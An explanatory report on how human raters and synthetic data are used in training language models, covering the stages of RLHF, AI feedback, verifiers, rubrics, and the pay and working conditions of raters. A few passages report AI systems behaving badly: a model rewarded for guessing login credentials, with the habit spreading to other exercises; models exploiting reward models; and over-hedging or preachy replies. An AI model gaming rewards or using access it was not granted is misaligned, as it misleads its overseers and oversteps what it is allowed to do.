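# Human raters and synthetic data in AI training: how the work is done and how much human judgement remains

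## Where people enter the making of AI training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it rather than by writing rules. They adjust its internal numbers until its output comes closer to the examples they supply or earns a better score. Those examples and scores are the training data. Companies pay people, called raters, to write, compare, grade or correct some of this data. A growing share is synthetic, meaning that other models generate it and often grade it too.

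Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text for Claude Opus 5. People wrote much of that text, but for other purposes. In the second phase, post-training, the model learns to follow instructions instead of just continuing text. Raters do most of their work in this phase.

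### One prompt from start to finish

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 from its pretrained model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of a prompt, the text a user types in. The description below follows this prompt through every stage to make the process easier to understand, although OpenAI divided its prompts among the stages and may not have used this one in all of them.

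OpenAI's raters wrote the first prompts for training InstructGPT, because GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions. Later, most prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user and screened the training prompts for personal details.

GPT-3 on its own responds poorly to such requests. In one example, which the researchers picked to show how it differs from InstructGPT, a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as though continuing a list of exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

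Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first remedy. A rater writes a good story about a wise frog, and the developers adjust the model to make that story's words more probable after the prompt. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this stage. The model learns to imitate good answers, but the data doesn't show which of two passable stories is better.

Preference data fills that gap. The model writes several frog stories, and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer the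 first. Equal scores mean even odds, and a rater should pick a story that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes a new frog story, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts for which no rater had written or ranked anything. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its fine-tuned version, because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and too much training on its scores can produce answers that score well without being good.

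A rater's choices, and the instructions behind them, therefore affect the model's responses to far more than the stories being compared. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Its answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there were too many unpredictable factors to say what would happen.

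Developers of leading models now repeat these stages over many rounds of training, and sometimes train specialised models that they merge at the end, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert. The kinds of work people contribute have changed less than the number of rounds.

### Six places where a person can act

1. Writing the prompt. A rater, a customer or a researcher decides what the model will practise on.
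2. Writing the answer. A person supplies the text to imitate, or corrects a model's draft. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, annotators rewrote some of an earlier model's reasoning to make it more readable.
3. Judging answers. A person ranks, scores or critiques what a model has written. Guidelines for raters belong here as well, since people apply them.
4. Writing the rule or rubric by which a machine judges. This may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a list of principles or a rubric, which is a written checklist of criteria, often with weights.
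5. Setting the filter. Someone decides which generated material to discard before training, and how strict to be.
6. Auditing the result. People inspect a sample of what the automatic steps have produced, and repair the process if they find faults.

The same person may work at several of these points in one sitting. Automating a task at one point also tends to create work for people at another. For example, when a model does the judging, someone has to specify the criteria.

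Auditing training exercises can matter as much as the original labels. While training Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that this behaviour had spread to other exercises. The company then audited every exercise of that kind and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, according to its *System Card* (2026).

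### From human ratings to AI feedback, verifiers and rubrics

Researchers first used human feedback in this way on simulated robots and Atari games, and then to train models that summarise text. With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended it to almost any written request, using a team of about 40 contractors it had screened with a test. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, showed about the same preference. That makes it less likely that the model had only picked up the original contractors' habits, although both groups came from the same vendors.

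Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences came from raters who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a model instead of people to choose the less harmful of two answers. The researchers, at Anthropic, started with 42,496 prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into saying something harmful, and had a model write another 140,335. A model answered each prompt, criticised its own answer against a written principle and revised it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Another model then compared pairs of new answers, again using a principle, such as choosing the reply that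 a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Ratings that a model produces in place of a person are called AI feedback. The model made 182,831 comparisons, and the rest of the process was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one that Anthropic had trained on human harm ratings. Some of this advantage may come from better instructions to the workers rather than from the switch to a machine. When Anthropic collected the older ratings, it simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured evasive replies. In the new test, it told them to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one. People also still judged helpfulness, in 135,296 comparisons.

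AI feedback spread quickly once models became reliable enough to act as LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt to grade or compare answers. It was also helped by its low price, since a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent, by Lambert's 2026 figures in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Models have replaced people more in some tasks than in others. In SFT, answers from strong models have largely displaced those of human writers. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, but the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. People still create the questions and correct labels used to test models. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's ratings are consistent but may share the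 same bias.

In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can often check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. DeepSeek made the method famous a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that skipped SFT and learned to reason from two automatic scores, one for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and one for the required format. Its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had seen models exploit such reward models' weaknesses in large training runs.

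A verifier needs a task with a checkable answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but says this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness. No program can establish that a story is good, for example. R1-Zero showed the same limitation. It reasoned well but wrote poorly, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To turn it into a general assistant, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for everyday requests. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another of its models, and another on 106,000 answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

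Rubrics are meant to bring some of the verifier's precision to work that has no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an LLM judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single score. This approach has brought experts back into the process. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to define good work in fields that have no objective test. One of them, a former content marketer who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, and then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterwards.

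The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to models. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the services of people who write rubrics, but the spending on this work also supports it.

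People still do ordinary rating. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic also uses crowdworkers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. This evidence suggests that AI feedback, verifiers and rubrics have mostly added to human rating rather than replaced it.

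### Human judgement inside synthetic data

The overall share of training examples that people wrote or labelled doesn't show which kinds of examples they worked on. In *Constitutional AI*, people made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, but none of the comparisons about harm.

Yet people shaped every one of those machine-made labels. They wrote the sixteen principles for the comparisons, the worked examples that showed the judging model its task, and about 23% of the baiting prompts. Their ratings of helpfulness had also trained the model that wrote and revised the first answers. Because the process drew one principle at random for each comparison, each principle governed about 11,400 labels on average, so rewording one can change thousands of labels without adding any human ones. When the trained model became preachy, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared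 for", the researchers tried rewording the principles and thought its behaviour improved.

Verifiers also depend on human decisions. An answer key determines whether a result is correct but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out, not what to reward or by how much. A developer may also want to reward style, consistency or brevity. DeepSeek, for example, added a reward for keeping to one language because people found the result easier to read, and accepted slightly worse performance. Its 66,000 machine-judged pairs also depended on human choices. Some of the prompts came from users who had agreed to share them, and DeepSeek chose to keep only those pairs in which the judging model's average scores differed by more than one point.

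The human contribution can also be very small. Developers often have a model write the rubrics, one for each prompt. Lambert reproduces the instructions a person wrote for one such system, which ask for 7 to 20 weighted criteria and explain what counts as essential, optional or a pitfall. It is hard to know how far the finished rubrics reflect that person's judgement rather than the model's unless somebody reads a sample of them.

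Public disclosures do not detail where people enter the making of training data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it used preference data, feedback and conversations from users, and synthetic data, some of it from models it has not released, but it does not give the share of each. Even exact shares would not show who wrote the principles, how strict the filters were, or whether anyone read the data that passed them.

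## Hiring, paying and supervising raters

The people who rate a model's answers rarely work for the company that trains it. An AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Google orders data from a vendor, which recruits the raters, sets their deadlines and checks their work. Some raters are employees of the vendor, and many are independent contractors. The laboratory decides what data it wants and how much to spend, but it has less direct control over who does the work and under what pressure.

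### From laboratory to vendor to contractor

About half a dozen AI developers buy training data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. The vendors include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Mercor started in 2023 as a site that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Handshake, a job board for people early in their careers, began connecting its users with data work in 2025, when employers posted fewer ordinary jobs there.

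Google uses a longer chain of companies to rate its Gemini chatbot. It outsources the work to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, and to other firms. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that thousands of contractors do this work and that most of GlobalLogic's are in the United States. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Two people rating the same chatbot may therefore have different employers and different rights to paid leave.

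Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data vendors, according to Silva's investigation for the research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. The count relies on public information and is probably too low. Silva also found that a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, which makes vendors dependent on their largest customers. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google then left Scale, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta, and a month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

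Nobody has published a reliable count of the workforce. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, though that figure probably includes many who rarely work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that, according to an internal document, OpenAI's projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

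Mercor paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. By August 2026 it was paying them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star. Divided among 30,000 people, $4 million is about $133 each per day, which could pay for one hour of a specialist's time or a full day at less than $17 an hour.

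### From generalists to professionals

Scale and Surge supplied the thousands of people who wrote and graded answers for early chatbots. According to Dzieza, the industry began to worry in about 2025 that this kind of grading produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, and developers then turned to professionals and rubrics.

The work is now divided into many specialised tasks. Some people write rubrics and others grade them. Some write the ideal answer, or write out the reasoning that leads to it in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Others look for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. Mercor assembles teams of bankers, lawyers or consultants to play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more documents for it. Another team uses these documents to set problems for a model.

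Vendors advertise for chefs, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and experts in early-teen humour. They also look for journalists, because judging whether a text is clear and accurate is editorial work, as Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* explains. Many recruits have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees taking on side work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

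Raters' expertise may not match the work they are given. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited biologists and then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Until late 2024, Google encouraged Gemini raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A laboratory that pays for expertise therefore needs to know who rated each item, as well as what qualifications the vendor's raters have.

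### How vendors screen applicants

Katya, the former content marketer who wrote rubrics for Mercor, came to the company through a recruiter's advertisement for copywriting work that paid $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she agreed to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

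Automated interviews let vendors consider more applicants cheaply. Keeping a surplus of approved contractors also costs little, because they earn nothing between projects and have no right to paid leave or unemployment benefits. Vendors can therefore start a large project quickly, but most applicants wait for work. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, which Dzieza found was not unusual.

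Confidentiality rules make it hard for raters to prove their experience. Projects have code names, managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and raters may describe their work only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps laboratories hold down prices, because raters cannot use their experience to bargain for more. The next vendor also has little besides its own tests to judge them by. InstructGPT's raters could take doubtful cases straight to OpenAI's researchers, but raters several companies removed from the laboratory seldom can.

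### What raters earn

The highest pay figures come from advertisements. Surge has offered start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by Slashdot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. A Mercor listing cited in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offers financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds portfolios and plans retirements. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the going rate for specialists at $100 an hour or more.

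An advertised rate doesn't show how many people get it, for how many hours, or for how long. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, but nearly every worker he interviewed said that pay fell, demands grew and deadlines shortened as projects went on. Katya's third project was like her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time.

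In the best-documented pay cut, in November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people were labelling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It cited "scope changes" and invited them to join a new project at $16. Lindsay, a graphic designer who had worked on the first project, found the new job exactly the same. Business Insider separately reported that Mercor had dropped thousands of contractors from a Meta project and that some received offers of similar work at lower pay. The $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but that minimum protects only employees, not independent contractors. Class-action suits accuse Mercor, Surge and Scale of misclassifying workers as contractors.

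### A union survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers the other end of the American pay range. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), published the study with TechEquity in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through networks of workers. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

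Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce effective pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.75.

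Other answers relate more directly to data quality. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% thought their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Some 36% called their training ineffective. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay.

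These percentages describe only the people who answered. There is no list of American data workers from which to draw a random sample, and a survey that spreads through a union's contacts is likely to attract people with grievances. The organisers also campaign for better conditions. Even in a random sample of 160, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Some subgroups are tiny. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective hourly pay, including waiting time, and 16 of them (73%) believed it had sometimes fallen below the minimum wage.

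Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. Independent contractors make up 23% of respondents in one place and 19% in another. In the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they have not trained for, but the detailed answers add up to 83%, including people who get such tasks about once a month.

The survey is still good evidence that unpaid waiting, unclear standards and tight time limits exist at several vendors, and the interviews show how they affect the work. It cannot establish how common these problems are across the country or whether one vendor is worse than another. Its $15 median does not contradict the advertisements for $100 an hour, because most respondents were not in the specialist market.

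For a much larger European survey, the researcher Claartje ter Hoeven and her team posted a short questionnaire as a paid task on several platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it, according to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. Many were highly educated but struggled to get ordinary jobs, for example because they were migrants or had family to care for. Recruiting through the platforms depends less on a union's contacts, but it misses people who have already left them.

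### Lower-wage countries

Vendors recruit worldwide, and pay can be far lower in some countries than in others. Just Tech puts pay at less than $2 an hour for workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa who generate and label training data through platforms and companies such as Sama. Silva cites reports from 2024 that workers in Kenya faced very low wages, insecure jobs and exposure to harmful content. In the Philippines, people labelling images for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI said in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave.

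Workers' own accounts include details that wage figures omit. Tech Policy Press reported that one contributor to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers describe their own conditions, described nightmares about doing the work. Such accounts can reveal a hazard that an employer has missed, but they don't show how many people it affects.

Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, has compared conditions more systematically. Its surveys found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries, even when people worked for the same client, did the same tasks and performed as well or better. Differences in the quality of work therefore do not fully explain the lower pay there. Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, all of which scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed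 a living wage.

Appen replied to SOMO that it has since introduced pay rates of at least the local minimum wage and offers wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". It said its contributors choose when and how much to work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimums. Amazon pointed to supply-chain standards that require safe working conditions and respectful treatment. Checking whether the companies follow these policies would require records of payments and of all hours worked, including unpaid ones.

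At the low-wage end of the market, Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is closing and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026), who saw a letter to Sama's creditors, reports this in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

### Deadlines, monitoring and cancelled projects

Raters usually work under other raters. A reviewer can catch mistakes but can also introduce them. A former worker on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone with no business background had marked down a business expert's answer. Managers advised doing more good work to raise the average score instead of appealing, so the wrong correction could stay in the data.

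Mercor tracks its contractors' time with a program called Insightful, which records their activity to the second and asks whether they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, grew so afraid of losing the work that he turned Insightful off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid after he passed the target time. Companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and prevent cheating, but it led Chris to under-record his hours, and a manager who used those records to set the next deadline would make it too short.

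Time limits can affect what raters do in several ways:

- They may skip hard items. A third of the respondents with time limits in the union survey skipped or escalated tasks every week because the limits were too short. If those are mostly long or difficult tasks, the finished data will contain too few of them.
- They may judge without looking properly. A Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a video that could last three hours broke the rules.
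- They may have a reason to find a fault that isn't there. On one Outlier project, people had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

None of these accounts includes a measured error rate, so they show how the data could be harmed but not by how much. A developer could measure the harm by giving the same items to similar raters under different time limits and comparing their answers with an expert's.

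Much of the insecurity comes from the way laboratories buy data. A laboratory finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch, then work stops while the laboratory trains on it and checks the results. The laboratory may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Or the laboratory may decide that it has enough data, that it now wants only organic chemists, or that another vendor is cheaper.

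This explains why Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. When work returned, managers gave half an hour's notice, and people stopped whatever they were doing to claim tasks before they ran out. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That describes the contract fairly, but quality still suffers when people who have learned a project's guidelines leave and newcomers start again.

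Raters who complain may also fear losing their jobs. In 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Goreja (2025) notes that many of them linked this to their efforts to raise concerns about pay and conditions. Earlier that year, Fortune (2025) reported on a labour complaint over GlobalLogic's limits on raters' discussion of pay, which followed the circulation of a union questionnaire. Raters are often the first to notice confusing instructions, so a laboratory may hear less about them if raters are afraid to speak up. One fact checker in the union study guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

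In 2024, Google Help contractors at the outsourcing company Accenture won a union contract that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and forbids software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

### Raters who use AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies had dismissed multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. Cox had spoken to three such contractors and obtained internal documents, which are separate from the leaked documents about Project Lily.

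The rules forbid contractors to use AI for their tasks. A document for the people who review other contractors' work also bans AI detectors, including GPTZero, because they "are not reliable." Reviewers may not use AI to assess work or write feedback, and this includes the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. When they suspect a contractor of using AI, they must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They must also keep their reasons from the contractor, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

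Reviewers look for repeated words, work finished very quickly, and punctuation typical of AI, which might include too many dashes. They post examples in chat channels and ask each other, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

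Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said that when it confirms someone has used AI to complete a task, it removes them immediately.

If a rater submits a chatbot's answer as their own, the developer trains on synthetic data while believing that a person wrote it. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the developer pays a person's rate for a judgement it could have bought far more cheaply from a model, and loses the independent opinion it wanted as a check on models.

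The reviewers' method can mistake human work for AI output, because a fluent expert may work fast and many people use dashes. Reviewers who agree that a text looks like AI may only share the same suspicion, and nobody can tell how often they are right without testing them on texts of known origin. Keeping their reasons secret makes evasion harder but also prevents an innocent person from answering them. Drafts, notes or a short conversation about the work would be fairer evidence than style alone.

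Pressure seems to drive some of the cheating. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the request sound more human. Employers have sometimes encouraged AI use. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said managers wanted more ratings in less time, so they told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves.

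This evidence shows that raters use AI, but not how many do. One of Cox's sources said companies had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which might mean one in a hundred or one in five. The number of dismissals would not reveal how many raters use AI either, because it depends on how hard reviewers look and how often they are wrong.

Crowd workers do small tasks on open platforms. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. To detect language model use, they trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's on this task, and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text in. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. With only 44 people, chance alone could move the result by about 14 points in either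 direction.

This is consistent with the ban on detectors. Veselovsky and colleagues built their detector for a single task, checked it against keystrokes and used it to estimate what share of the workers had used a language model. Researchers can adjust such an estimate for a known error rate, but a vendor that dismisses a rater has to be right about that person.

In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model for a summarising task when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. The summaries people wrote with AI were good but more alike.

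Neither result carries over directly to professional vendors in 2026. Mercor's contractors risk losing much better-paid work if they cheat, and software monitors them as they work. But models have improved greatly since 2023, and tight deadlines add to the temptation to use them. Summarising also differs from choosing between two answers, where a rater who consults a chatbot leaves no text that might reveal it. A laboratory that wants its own figure would have to run a similar test on its own tasks. The follow-up study suggests that a clear ban on AI use would reduce it but not end it.

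### Raters who choose bad answers on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answers to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous account, so it does not show how common sabotage is.

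If careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and 5% of all ratings come from people who choose at random, the share of correct choices falls to 78.5%. If that 5% comes from people who always pick the worse answer, the share falls to 76%. Deliberate sabotage does more than twice as much damage as indifference in this example, because each bad choice pushes the reward model in the wrong direction instead of just adding noise.

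The contractor's excuse is therefore reasonable for a project with hundreds of raters, provided that few of them do the same, but much weaker for specialist work. If one of ten doctors on a medical project always picked the worse answer, and all ten rated equally often, the share of correct choices would fall to 72%. If only one doctor rated each question, nobody could catch the bad ratings by comparing them with a colleague's.

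## Setting the rating task and turning ratings into a training signal

### Project Lily

On OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors pick a task from a dashboard and summarise the user's request before they rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. According to one of the instruction guides Cox saw, an excellent answer should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and be clear, natural and suitably warm. Writing the summary first gives the contractor a standard for judging the answers. It also lets a second person see whether a low rating came from a bad answer or a misread request.

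Many of the rules concern tone. Reviewers look for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and flattery, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not that it is a chef or knows how something feels. The work pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

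Although the guide calls for accurate help, Tech Times UK reports that reviewers flag only obvious mistakes. Such ratings can improve a model's tone, but OpenAI needs another way to check whether a fluent answer is true. If the rules change so that emojis are acceptable in May but a fault in June, a developer who pools both months' ratings trains the model on contradictory instructions. The developer could separate the ratings by recording which version of the guide applied to each one.

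Developers can learn from real prompts what people ask, but the prompts can contain private details, and some users ask ChatGPT not to share the conversation. The dashboard hides usernames but sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the person may live.

Before contractors see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal information such as contact details and passwords. According to OpenAI's description of the model, the filter reads the text in a single pass and estimates which of eight categories each token belongs to. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and indirect references, and that it can mask too much or too little when a text is short. Missed information exposes the user, but excessive masking can also spoil the rating, since a reviewer can't judge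 advice about a child's medicine if the filter has removed the date of birth. Reviewers must escalate any personal information the filter misses.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews conversations only from users who have switched the setting on, and removes account identifiers first. OpenAI may use consumers' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Constantin argues that hiding names does not remove a company's duty to inform people in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that this duty begins when the company collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify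 them.

### Four ways to rate an answer

The simplest rating task is to choose the better of two answers. This is quick, and raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. It suits qualities people recognise more easily than they can define, such as warmth or humour. But the choice doesn't show why the rater preferred one answer, or whether either is any good. If both answers to a tax question are wrong, the less wrong one is still marked as better. A "both bad" button lets raters report this, and a written critique explains the choice, though it takes more of the rater's time.

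Numerical scales let raters record more about each answer. In HelpSteer, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2023, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can train a model to predict all five scores and decide later how much each should count, for example to get short answers on a phone and longer ones in a textbook.

The rater then has to make five judgements instead of one, and people use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, while a lenient rater would give them 4 and 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B appears better by a point. Having the same person score every answer to a prompt helps avoid this. Scales are worth the added difficulty when a developer wants to control several qualities separately or enforce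 a minimum standard.

When a rater rewrites an answer, the developer can use the new version for SFT or pair it with the original as preference data. If the rater changed only one false sentence, that pair isolates the fault far better than two unrelated answers. Rewriting is usually slow, and it works only if the rater can do that part of the task better than the model. It suits specific faults that a person can repair, such as the hard-to-read reasoning that DeepSeek's annotators rewrote.

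With a rubric, people can do most of their work before any answer exists, and a model can then grade any number of answers. The initial cost is high. Each of Katya's tasks for Mercor took hours, and at $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 before anyone reviews it. Spread over 1,000 answers, that comes to 13.5 cents each, plus the cost of running the grading model. Rubrics therefore make sense for prompts that will be used many times in training, in fields where experts can state their requirements, but they are a poor way to grade jokes.

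### From votes to a reward

Developers commonly turn pairwise choices into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It is the rule behind the scores, or rewards, that InstructGPT's reward model gave to answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's reward.

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Solving for the difference that matches a given split of votes gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 72% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94.

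Rewards of 0.94 and 0 fit this vote just as well as rewards of 5.94 and 5. A reward can therefore show how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, but not whether it is good enough to publish.

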